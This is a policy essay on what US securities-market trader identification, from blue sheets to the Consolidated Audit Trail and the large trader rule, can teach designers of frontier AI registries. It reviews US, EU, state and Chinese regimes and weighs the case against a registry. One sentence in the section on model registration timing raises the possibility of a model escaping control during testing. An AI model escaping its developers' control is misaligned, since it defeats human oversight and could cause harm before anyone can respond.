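# Lessons from US Securities Trader Identification for Registries of Frontier AI

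## How US securities regulators find out who is trading

Trader identification means connecting a purchase or sale of securities to the person who decided on it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of US securities markets, has used a succession of systems to do this. The oldest was a questionnaire on blue paper, and the newest is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a central database of orders, changes, cancellations and trades in US stocks and listed options. In April 2026 the SEC asked for public comment in a comprehensive review of the CAT and the other systems, including how they are run and paid for, so the CAT's future is unsettled. People who design registries of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models and the computing clusters that train them, face a related problem and can draw on decades of experience from the securities markets.

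### Why a trade does not show the trader

An investor who wants to buy shares normally places an order with a broker-dealer, a firm registered to trade securities for customers or for itself, rather than directly with an exchange. The broker-dealer can send the order to an exchange or to an alternative trading system (a private venue outside the exchanges), or can sell the customer shares from its own holdings. It can also split the order among venues, combine it with other customers' orders, or pass it to a second broker-dealer, which has the same choices. When a venue matches two orders, it records the names of the broker-dealers that handled them but not the names of the customers, which stay in the broker-dealers' own records.

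Even a name from those books may not show who is trading. The holder of an account is often not the person who decides what it trades, as when an adviser manages a client's money, and one customer can appear under different names at different firms. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), the release that adopted the rule behind the CAT, explains that when regulators can see only a broker-dealer's total order flow, the trades of many innocent customers can together look like manipulation, and one customer's real manipulation can be hidden among other customers' orders. Wash trading, in which someone trades with himself to fake activity in a stock, is even harder to catch if he uses accounts at two brokers, because neither firm's records link both sides of the trade to him.

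The markets themselves are the first to police trading. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, each exchange is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), which means it makes rules for its member firms and enforces both those rules and federal securities law against them. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the SRO for broker-dealers. It took its present form in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) combined with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. The SEC supervises all the SROs and also runs its own investigations. It oversees 26 exchanges, 109 alternative trading systems and more than 3,300 broker-dealers, according to *The SEC Must Not Kill The CAT* (Schiffrin, 2025), a paper for the advocacy group Better Markets.

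Trading used to be more concentrated. The New York Stock Exchange handled 79.1 percent of the volume in its listed stocks in 2005, but only 25.1 percent in 2009, according to *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (Schapiro, 2010), the then SEC chair's testimony to a Senate subcommittee. The other venues that handled the rest each kept their own records.

### Blue sheets and the first order audit trails

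For several decades, regulators identified traders by sending broker-dealers questionnaires known as "blue sheets" after the color of the paper. In the late 1980s, with trading volumes rising fast, the SEC and the SROs replaced the paper with a common electronic format, the electronic blue sheets (EBS), and in 2001 the SEC wrote the system into its rules. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes this history and the information firms must provide.

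Broker-dealers still send blue sheet data only when a regulator asks for it, usually about particular securities and dates. For each executed trade, they report the security, date, price, amount and account number. If the trade was for a customer, they add the customer's name, address, taxpayer number and employer. In 2012, a complete set of answers could take days or weeks to arrive.

Blue sheets cover only executed trades, so they don't show orders that a trader places to move a price and then cancels. As the SEC described the system in 2012, the data also gave the day of a trade but, for most traders, not the time. Firms drew the data from the back-office records of clearing brokers (the firms that settle trades), and when a broker had filled a large order in many pieces, those records often held only an average price. To reconstruct one day's trading in one stock, staff might have to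 send hundreds of requests. These limits matter little in an insider trading case, where the main question is who bought before the news, but they matter a great deal when regulators need to know what happened to a whole market. A Senate report had already pointed out in 1990 that the system was not designed for that.

Regulators could get a quicker first look from the clearing system's daily report, which listed the number of trades and the volume in each stock by clearing firm. Investigators could use it to see which firms to ask, but they could learn little else from it.

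Systematic records of orders resulted from enforcement cases. A 1996 settlement of SEC proceedings against the NASD required the NASD to build the Order Audit Trail System (OATS). Member firms submitted a daily file of their orders and trades in Nasdaq-listed shares at the end of each day. The NASD, and later FINRA, extended the system to shares traded off the exchanges and, by 2011, to all exchange-listed stocks. A second settlement, in 2000, required a group of options exchanges to build a counterpart, the Consolidated Options Audit Trail System (COATS), for orders, quotations and trades in options.

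OATS and COATS both improved on the blue sheets, but neither identified the customer. OATS identified only the broker-dealer that handled an order. It also omitted trading on the exchanges and the orders that market makers (firms that stand ready to buy and sell a stock) entered for their own account. Despite the "Consolidated" in its name, COATS was largely fragmented, since each options exchange kept its own version in its own format.

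OATS was also slow. FINRA needed about an hour to acknowledge a file, another day to find formatting errors, and two more business days to find errors in the content. The firm then had up to five business days to correct them. Surveillance that compared one firm's orders with another's typically began five business days after the data came in.

The SEC had no direct access to OATS or the other SROs' audit trails, so it had to request the data from the SROs. To find out which customer had traded and when, its staff took the order data from an SRO, matched it by hand with blue sheets to get the name, and then went to the broker's own order system for the exact time. The SEC wrote that this could take many months, and that investigators sometimes gave up trying to establish when the trades had happened.

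### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

The records were in this state when US stock prices collapsed and recovered within about twenty minutes on a Thursday afternoon. Investors were worried about Greece's finances, and at 2:42 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was already down 3.9 percent. By Schapiro's account, the Dow lost another 573 points in the next five minutes and touched 9,872.57, which was 9.16 percent below the previous day's close. It then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half, and finished the day down 3.20 percent. Trading never stopped, because the rules for a market-wide halt required a fall of 10 percent, or 20 percent that late in the day.

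Schiffrin puts the temporary loss of market value at nearly $1 trillion. Some individual stocks fell much further than the index. Procter & Gamble fell about 36 percent, and another stock opened above $40, traded at a penny, and closed above $40 again. Prices like that came from "stub quotes", placeholder bids of about a cent that market makers post to satisfy a rule and never expect to be filled. When the genuine bids ran out, automatic sell orders were filled at the stub quotes. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel trades at prices 60 percent or more away from those of 2:40 p.m., which affected 326 securities. About 70 percent of the securities that had fallen that far were exchange-traded funds, baskets of stocks that trade like a single share.

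Nobody knew at the time why the flash crash of May 6, 2010 had happened. The SEC investigated it with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the two agencies had very different data. The CFTC mainly studied the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 stock index. All E-Mini trading takes place on one market, and the CFTC had collected the relevant data within a few weeks. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman 2010), a speech by an SEC official who worked on the inquiry, reports that buyers' standing orders in the E-Mini amounted to about 100,000 contracts in the morning. They fell to under 50,000 by mid-afternoon and 15,000 at 2:40, then to about 1,000 over the next four minutes or so.

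At 2:32, a single firm began selling 75,000 contracts into this thinning market, using an algorithm with no limit on price or time. The official report did not name the firm, but officials confirmed to the Los Angeles Times (2010) that it was Waddell & Reed. Half of the contracts sold after 2:45, when the E-Mini was already recovering, which complicates the case that the order caused the decline. The CFTC's second-by-second analysis showed a less direct effect, in which the order changed how other traders behaved over several minutes.

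To find out whether buyers had left the stock market as well as futures, and if so, which they left first, the SEC needed the order books for thousands of stocks, which show all the standing offers to buy and sell at each moment. Every exchange had its own formats and conventions. Staff tried to build the books from OATS and the exchanges' audit trails but failed, chiefly because they could not remove duplicate orders or put events from different sources in the right sequence. They instead combined data from the four exchanges that could supply order books, a total of more than 5.3 billion records.

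Accounts of how long this took differ, mostly because they measure different things. Berman said a dedicated team took three months and had everything in one database by the middle of August. The SEC said it took nearly five months to get an accurate picture of the order books, which covered only an estimated 90 percent of the day's trading and orders. The staff worked mostly minute by minute because people who knew the data warned them that a reconstruction to the millisecond was impossible. Meanwhile, teams of 20 or more interviewed up to three or four trading firms a day about what they had done and why. Many firms had pulled back because they could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real.

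The final report, published on September 30, 2010, found that the shortage of buyers in stocks was real and had followed the one in futures. Berman told his audience that if a consolidated audit trail had existed, "I could have delivered this speech a few months ago."

The delay came mainly from linking orders, which took months, rather than from missing names. The CFTC had found the large seller by the preliminary report, twelve days after the crash, and SEC staff could identify 17 high-frequency trading firms that accounted for 40 to 50 percent of the dollar volume in stocks. The crash is therefore excellent evidence for keeping a single record of activity across markets, but weaker evidence for attaching every customer's identity to it. The case for recording identity rests more on manipulation and insider trading.

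### Large trader registration and the Consolidated Audit Trail

Schapiro told the Senate that SEC staff had been working on an audit trail rule since the summer of 2009, and the SEC proposed a register of large traders in April 2010, a few weeks before the May 6 crash. The crash, which people often describe as the origin of the CAT and Schiffrin calls the impetus, made this work more urgent and publicly demonstrated the need for it.

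The large trader rule came first because it was easier. Under Rule 13h-1, adopted in July 2011, anyone who trades at least two million shares or $20 million in a day, or ten times that in a month, must file a Form 13H with the SEC. The SEC issues the trader a number, which the trader gives to every broker-dealer it uses. The brokers record the trader's transactions under that number and, when the SEC asks, report them through the blue sheet system, now including the time of execution. The rule gave the SEC a list of the biggest participants and a way to collect their trades from many firms at once. It added no information about orders, cancellations or people who trade below the threshold, and it depends first on large traders identifying themselves. The SEC saw it partly as a stopgap until it had a more complete system.

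The SEC proposed a more complete system, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), on May 26, 2010, and voted to adopt the final rule on July 11, 2012. The rule required the exchanges and FINRA to jointly submit a detailed plan for the system (SEC, 2012). The SEC approved that plan in 2016, and the self-regulatory organizations declared the CAT fully in place in July 2024.

Exchanges, FINRA and broker-dealers report to the Consolidated Audit Trail. They send a record each time a firm receives, originates, routes, changes, cancels or executes an order, and the operator of the database links these records into one history of the order from start to finish. The SEC first wanted the data in real time, but after the industry objected, it accepted a deadline of 8 a.m. Eastern time on the next trading day.

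The consolidated audit trail was meant to let regulators look across markets without first assembling the data. The SEC gave the example of a broker-dealer that places sell orders on several venues, to suggest that everyone is selling a stock, and then buys it cheaply on another. Each exchange would see only part of the pattern. With all the orders in one place, staff could search for such patterns routinely, and could reconstruct a crash or check a tip from the public without requesting data from every market. In 2012, according to Thomases's trade-press opinion piece *A Step in the Right Direction*, Nasdaq, NYSE Euronext, Direct Edge and FINRA all supported the idea, and the only dispute was over next-day reporting.

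The system covers stocks and listed options but not futures, so it would not have captured the E-Mini sale at the center of the Flash Crash. JD Supra's *SEC Adopts Rule to Require Consolidated Audit Trail for Markets* notes that the final rule also dropped a proposed requirement to identify the ultimate beneficial owners of accounts, and that two of the five commissioners withheld their votes because they thought the rule was too weak.

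In January 2026 the SEC went further and approved an amendment under which the CAT no longer has to collect customers' names and addresses. A regulator can use a coded identifier to follow one customer's trading across brokers, but has to ask the firms who the customer is. According to the SEC, the only ways to get that information now are manual requests and the blue sheets, which are still running. FINRA shut down OATS in 2021.

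### The comparison with AI registries

An AI registry is a record, kept by or for a government, of AI chips and computing clusters, models, developers or deployers (the organizations that put a model to use). The comparison with securities is plausible because in both cases an intermediary often stands between the actor and the activity. A cloud company that rents out chips knows which account is paying and roughly how much computing it uses, much as a broker-dealer knows its customer, while an outsider sees only a busy data center. One developer can rent from several cloud companies and also own chips. The organization that runs a model may not be the one that trained it, just as the holder of a brokerage account may not be the one who decides on its trades. A government that wants to know who is training or using powerful models would need some way to link actors to their activity, which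 the SEC has been trying to do for securities trading since it requested records on blue paper forms. The comparison is inexact because stock trades are far more standardized than training runs, and broker-dealers kept customer records long before anyone asked them for order data.

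## Existing and proposed registries of AI compute, models and deployers

AI registries differ in what they list. A compute registry records chips and clusters, along with their owners and locations, so it shows who has the means to train a powerful model. A model registry records what developers have trained or plan to train. A deployer registry records where models are used, for example in a bank's lending decisions or a police force's face recognition. Google would belong on all three lists because it owns data centers, trains models and sells products built on them.

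Several laws that people call AI registries require companies to publish safety documents on their own websites or report incidents to a government office, but they do not create a list. A regulator relying on such a law may not know which companies it covers until they publish or report something. In a true registry, companies file an entry with the government before any incident occurs, as large traders do with Form 13H.

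### Compute

The US government came closest to a compute registry in September 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, proposed that owners of very large clusters and developers of very large models report to it every quarter. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had instructed Commerce to collect this information.

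The text in the Federal Register (2024) covered clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second. It also made training runs reportable at 10^26 operations of training compute (the total arithmetic used to train a model). A cluster running continuously at 10^20 operations per second would reach that threshold in about eleven and a half days. In practice clusters run well below their peak, so a cluster with that peak would probably take a month or more.

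Any US person or company that met either test would have had to email BIS its plans for the next six months by the fifteenth of January, April, July and October. BIS would have replied with detailed questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The executive order also called for each cluster's location and total computing power. A company that no longer had anything to report would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters. But a company that had never filed would not have had to confirm that it had nothing to report, so BIS could not have told from the lack of a filing alone whether the company was below the threshold or ignoring the rule.

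BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president survey industries important to national defense. The law keeps the results confidential, so only the government would have read the answers. Because the law concerns national defense, BIS justified the rule largely in military terms. It wanted to know how many US companies could build such models, whether the models were reliable enough for defense contractors, and whether foreign adversaries might steal them or use them to develop weapons. The proposal would not have let BIS stop a training run or order changes to a model. BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to qualify, and estimated that the paperwork would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year.

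President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, before Commerce had finished the rule, and Commerce never issued a final version. The SEC's systems are legally harder to undo because they rest on rules made under the Securities Exchange Act, and the SEC must normally give public notice and take comments before repealing such rules.

A separate Commerce proposal from January 2024, also never finalized, covered rented computing. It would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. The companies would also have had to tell Commerce when a foreign customer rented computing to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. They would have kept the identity records themselves, much as broker-dealers keep customer records under the blue sheet system. The proposal left out domestic customers,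 so it would not have identified a US start-up renting a large cluster.

Export controls offered another way to get the same information. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, capped the number of advanced chips that most countries could import. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the caps could rise if providers met security standards and agreed to strict reporting. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The Commerce Department later drafted a rule requiring US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, but withdrew it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

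Congress has also considered tracking the chips themselves. Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on May 15, 2025, in response to reports of smuggling into China. The bill would require makers of AI chips, such as Nvidia, to build in a way to verify a chip's location before exporting it (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is looser. It would let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms and give it up to a year after enactment to require one, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The options include on-site audits and company attestations. The most demanding option is a "ping", in which a computer at a known location sends the chip a signal and times the reply to determine the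 farthest away the chip could be.

Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but does not make them random or unannounced, so a company could move incriminating items off the site before the auditors arrived. This is a fair point, though it would matter less if Commerce chose pings. It is disputed whether pings would work on a large scale. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, described the bill's requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could do it. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

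The Chip Security Act is close to passage. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July on a move to add three export-control measures to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the plan needed on December 3, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), written the next day, before Congress had released the text. If the Chip Security Act becomes law in its committee form, Commerce will be able to check where exported chips are, but it will not learn who is using them or what they are training. The requirement also does not cover chips that stay in the United States.

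### Models

Biden's order also produced the only compulsory federal survey of frontier models so far. It applied to "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. Developers had to report their training plans, the security around the training, and who owned and held the model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. BIS sent the survey on January 26, 2024, to the companies it had identified as building such models or planning to. The quarterly rule was meant to keep the answers up to date, so after the order's repeal the government had only one round of answers and could not use the order to update them.

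A similar duty is in force in the European Union, where the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the US figure. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will, and can argue in the notification that the model does not pose this risk. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk. Providers give technical documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request, and it stays confidential. These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand information, test a model and, as a last resort, restrict it or have it withdrawn from the market. The duty to file, the list and the regulator's power to act on it make this a true model registry, though a limited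 one.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The public cannot read the incident reports.

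SB 53 is mainly a publication and incident-reporting law, and it does not require developers to enroll with the state. Its one registry-like feature is that large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months. Rules that apply only from public release do not cover such models.

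New York's RAISE Act began as a more demanding bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, and the amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It keeps the 10^26 and $500 million tests and the published frameworks, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, and requires large developers to file a statement there identifying the company and its main owners. These statements create a registry of developers, but detailed information about models still appears in published documents and incident reports.

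China has the oldest and by far the largest national system. *AI Model Registries*, a 2024 review of existing rules by the research group Convergence Analysis, traces it to provisions China announced in 2021 on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what people see in apps like TikTok. A provider whose algorithm has "public opinion properties" or could mobilize people must file its name, the field of use and a self-assessment within ten working days of launching the service. The government then extended the filing requirement to software that generates voices, images and video, and in 2023 to generative AI services such as chatbots.

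For a public chatbot, the procedure is more like licensing than filing. The provider submits a security assessment to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and in practice waits for approval before launch. A company that builds on an approved model goes through a simpler registration. The regulator publishes the names of approved services but not their assessments. It counted 302 approved generative services at the end of 2024 and just over 600 by November 2025. The number is large because the registry's primary purpose, according to Convergence Analysis, is to control content. A small chatbot with many users matters to a censor even if it took little computing to train, but a developer does not have to register a powerful model that it never offers to the public.

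### Deployers

The AI Act also creates an EU database of "high-risk" systems, which is the closest thing to a general registry of deployed AI. It covers systems used in listed fields such as education, hiring, credit, law enforcement and migration. Before selling such a system, the provider must enter its own name and contact details, the system's purpose, a short description of the data it uses and how it works, and the countries where it is available. Anyone can search the database, except for a restricted section on policing, migration and border control. A provider that believes a system in a listed field is exempt must still register it and summarize its reasons, so regulators can see who has claimed an exemption.

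Most entries in the AI Act's database will come from companies that sell AI systems. Among the organizations that use them, only public bodies have to register. If a private bank buys a credit-scoring system, the database will show the system and its maker but not the bank. Convergence Analysis expected the database to serve mainly as a contact directory alongside the Act's much heavier safety requirements, which still seems right.

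The registration duty was due to begin on August 2, 2026, with the rest of the high-risk rules. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start date to December 2, 2027, for systems in the listed fields. They also kept the requirement to register claimed exemptions, which the Commission had wanted to drop.

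In the United States, compulsory lists of AI deployers mostly cover government agencies. Federal agencies must compile an inventory of their AI uses every year, with limited exceptions, under the White House budget office's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026). New York City began listing its agencies' algorithmic tools after a mayoral order in 2019. These inventories let the public see which agencies use AI and for what. No federal rule requires private companies in general to file anything similar, so a regulator who learned of a dangerous fault in a widely used model would have to get the list of affected businesses from the developer.

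### Federal bills and state rules

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI or one that overrides the states' rules. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department group to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot by itself cancel a state statute. California's law therefore remains law, and New York's is due to take effect within weeks.

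In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

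*The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) presents another House bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), as a possible first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that it, too, would override state AI laws. The government needs to know that a model exists before it can block it, so such a law would probably require some form of notification. A law that preempted state rules without requiring notification would leave the country with less information about frontier models than it has now, because the California and New York reports could disappear with nothing to replace them.

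### The main proposals for a model registry

Two proposals describe a fuller model registry. The earlier is *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, a short article by Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They argue that governments know only what companies choose to tell them about frontier models, and that registration is an ordinary remedy already applied to corporations, laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and broker-dealers. Developers of models slightly more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, would have to disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. The disclosures would be confidential, and neither the model nor the training data would leave the company. The Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the registry at first.

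Hadfield and colleagues propose making it unlawful to use an unregistered model as well as to offer one. Customers would then ask developers for proof of registration, which would help enforce the rule. The large trader rule in securities is loosely similar, because it places duties on brokers as well as on large traders. Hadfield and colleagues also hope that registration will help to distinguish honest developers from dishonest ones. They concede that nearly everyone who complies will be harmless, but suggest that companies would single themselves out for investigation by evading the rule. This works only if the government has another way to detect companies that did not register.

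*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a much longer report for Convergence Analysis, turned the idea into a design. It proposes four purposes for a registry: to let governments monitor what frontier models can do, help them enforce rules against particular models, give them a basis for writing new rules, and build technical expertise in the civil service. Gillian Hadfield is an author of both this report and the earlier proposal, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly collaborated on the report, so agreement between the two proposals counts for less than agreement between independent groups.

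McKernon and colleagues recommend that each entry contain:

- the developer's legal name, structure, address and emergency contact
- the model's size, its general architecture, and whether its weights or code are public
- the computing used in training and later retraining, and the type of hardware
- the amount, type and origin of the training data
- the security measures that protect the model
- the results of any safety tests or benchmarks that the developer has run
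- the model's functions, and how the developer monitors it after release

A model would qualify if its training compute, training data or size exceeded a set figure, with a lower compute threshold for models in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Developers would confirm or update each entry twice a year. They could group related models into a family and file a full new entry only when a version exceeded the family's previous best by some margin, such as 20 percent in size or training compute. Grouping is sensible because the report counts at least fifty models that could be called GPT-3, but it also gives companies a reason to put unrelated models in one family. McKernon and colleagues try to prevent this by holding every model in a family to the standards of its most capable member.

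McKernon and colleagues' choice of timing is harder to defend. Commerce wanted notice of a training run up to six months ahead, but they would require registration only before a model's public release, and thought that quarterly reports would burden developers without adding much safety information. They reasonably point out that a developer cannot yet report what a model can do early in training, and that developers abandon many models before release. But they acknowledge that a model could do harm before release if it escaped control during testing or someone stole its weights. A developer would also never have to register a model it kept for its own use.

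### The case against a registry

McKernon and colleagues also list the drawbacks of a registry. It would hold trade secrets, and perhaps technical details that could help a careless or hostile group train a dangerous model. It would take developers' and officials' time. Developers also have reasons to avoid it, so without penalties its contents might be incomplete or wrong.

The burden looks small for a registry of this size. If 15 companies had shared the 5,000 hours that BIS estimated, each would have spent about 330 hours a year, or a few weeks' work for a small team at some of the world's richest companies. BIS had a reason to estimate low, but even several times as many hours would be hard to call an obstacle to innovation. Burden is a stronger objection to a registry that covers start-ups or thousands of deployers. The concern about secrets is more serious, because a good entry describes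 how a developer protects its weights, and that information would help someone steal them.

Companies may also fear what comes after registration. McKernon and colleagues insist that their registry is not a "foot in the door" for heavier regulation, and they would attach no license or safety standard to it. Yet the uses they foresee include licensing, restricted access to the most powerful models, mandatory off switches and, in extreme cases, pauses in development. A company that opposes those measures has a rational reason to oppose a registry that would make them easier to apply. Supporters would do better to admit this and defend the measures on their merits.

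The hardest objection to answer seems to be that there are too few frontier developers for a list of names to add much. BIS expected at most 15 companies to qualify, and it identified the likely developers and sent them a survey without a registry. A government that wants to know who trains the largest US models could start by calling a few companies. The SEC, by contrast, had no ready list of large traders before they had to register.

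That approach cannot give it dependable information about what those companies are doing, on a fixed schedule and with a penalty for false answers. This is a good reason to require regular reports from known companies, but such reports need not amount to much of a registry. A list becomes valuable when there are too many developers to know by name, or when some would prefer to stay unknown. BIS expected the number of qualifying companies to grow as the technology advanced, unless it raised the threshold. The need for a list of deployers is clearer because there are already far too many to telephone, yet deployer registries are the least developed type.

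### The regimes compared

| Regime | What it covers | Who files, and when | Who can read it | True registry? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce reporting rule (US) | Large clusters; models above 10^26 operations | Owners and developers, quarterly | Government only | Yes | Proposed 2024; never final |
| Cloud customer identification (US) | Foreign customers of cloud companies | Cloud companies, when a foreign customer trains a large model | Cloud companies hold identities; Commerce gets reports | No, records stay with firms | Proposed 2024; never final |
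| Chip Security Act (US) | Location of exported AI chips | Depends on the mechanism Commerce chooses | Mainly Commerce | Partly | Bill, expected in the annual defense bill |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Models above 10^25 operations | Developers, within two weeks | Public list; confidential documents | Yes | In force since August 2025 |
| SB 53 (California) | Models above 10^26 operations | Developers, at release and after incidents | Public frameworks; confidential reports | No, mainly publication and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
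| RAISE Act (New York) | Models above 10^26 operations | Large developers, with an ownership statement and incident reports | Public frameworks; state office gets reports | Yes, for developers | Takes effect January 2027 |
| China's filings | Recommendation algorithms; public generative AI | Providers, around launch | Public names; confidential assessments | Yes, and close to a license for chatbots | In force; over 600 generative services by November 2025 |
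| EU high-risk database | AI systems in listed fields | Providers and public-sector users, before sale or use | Mostly public | Yes, but few deployers | Duty starts December 2027 |
| Federal AI inventories (US) | Government uses of AI | Agencies, yearly | Mostly public | Yes, for government only | In force |
| Carnegie proposal (2023) | Models slightly above GPT-4 | Developers, before anyone uses the model | Government only | Yes | Not adopted |
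| Convergence Analysis proposal (2024) | Models above any of several thresholds | Developers, before release and twice a year | Mainly government | Yes | Not adopted |

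## Setting the activity level that triggers registration

Most of the AI regimes in the table apply above a numerical threshold, usually an amount of training compute. The SEC's large trader rule has also used numerical thresholds since 2011. Those thresholds have not changed, but the register has grown to roughly thirty times the size the SEC predicted.

### How Rule 13h-1 counts trading

Someone becomes a large trader by trading at least 2 million shares or $20 million of exchange-listed stocks and options in a calendar day, or at least 20 million shares or $200 million in a calendar month. If the shares cost more than $10 on average, the trader will reach the dollar threshold first.

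The SEC (2012) rule applies these limits to whoever exercises "investment discretion", meaning the person who decides what to trade. An adviser who makes decisions for 500 clients must add up the trades in all 500 accounts.

A fund manager who trades $19 million a day in shares that cost $50 each trades 380,000 shares a day, which is below both daily limits. After ten trading days, the total for the month is $190 million, still below the monthly limit of $200 million. On the eleventh day it reaches $209 million, and the manager has to register. Since a month has about 21 trading days, anyone who steadily trades about $9.5 million a day will end up close to the monthly limit. But the total resets each month, so the same manager could trade $19 million on each of the last ten trading days of March and the first ten of April, $380 million in all, without reaching any limit.

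Purchases and sales both count, and a trader may not subtract one from the other. A day trader with $1 million who buys and then sells that amount of stock ten times in a day has traded $20 million, and is a large trader despite owning nothing at the close. The SEC chose this rule because heavy trading can move prices whatever the trader's final position.

Options on a stock count as the shares they cover, normally 100 each. The SEC adopted the rule in *Large Trader Reporting* (2011), which gives the example of a person who trades 50,000 shares and 500 options on the same stock and so counts as trading 100,000 shares. An option can cost far less than the shares it covers, so someone who has spent little can qualify as a large trader. In 2015 the SEC allowed certain options traders to count the price they paid for the options instead, according to the SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork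 Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* (2021).

Gifts, court-ordered sales and employee stock awards don't count toward the registration threshold, because they are not ordinary investment decisions. After firms commented on the draft, the SEC also excluded mergers, company buybacks and stock loans. It refused to exempt charities or retirement plans as a class.

The limits apply to a whole corporate group. If a parent company has three subsidiaries that each trade $7 million a day, the group trades $21 million and the parent is a large trader, even though no subsidiary is one alone. The rule presumes that anyone with 25 percent of a company's voting shares controls it. Some financial firms objected that a minority owner might not be able to get the information it needed, and that a parent company often knows little about its subsidiaries' trading. The SEC answered that an owner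 with a quarter of the shares had enough influence to get the company to cooperate, and that the parent needed only each subsidiary's totals. Either the parent or the subsidiaries can file, as long as the filings cover every account.

AI companies' ownership ties would make such a presumption awkward. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent of it. Depending on the voting rights attached to that stake, a 25 percent test could have made Microsoft responsible for registering OpenAI's models as well as its own. An AI rule would need some test of control, but a test based on who directs the training might work better than one based on share ownership.

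A trader can also register voluntarily before reaching a limit. The SEC added this option after a trade group pointed out that firms near the limits would otherwise have to keep checking their totals. A trader who registers voluntarily takes on all the duties of a large trader. A trader who hasn't reached a limit for a full calendar year can file for inactive status, which ends the annual and quarterly updates until the trader reaches a limit again. An AI registry could easily copy both provisions, letting developers register early if they expect to cross a compute threshold and stop filing if they have stopped training large models.

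### Why the register outgrew the forecast

The SEC chose the limits to catch anyone whose trading amounted to about 0.01 percent of the market's daily total. They were higher than the limits in two earlier proposals, which it did not adopt. In 1991 it had proposed a daily limit of 100,000 shares or $4 million, and in 1994 it proposed $10 million, or 200,000 shares worth at least $2 million.

In 2011 the SEC expected about 400 large traders. One commenter thought there might be 400 among options traders alone, but the SEC replied that most of them would belong to corporate groups that filed once. The commenter was closer, since by 2021 the SEC estimated that 9,750 large traders a year would file updates, up from 6,600 in its previous estimate, and that another 1,175 would register for the first time. The SEC's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Extension* (2024) gives only the total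 hours of paperwork, which imply about 12,550 large traders filing updates and 1,560 new ones a year if each filer took as long as in the 2021 estimate.

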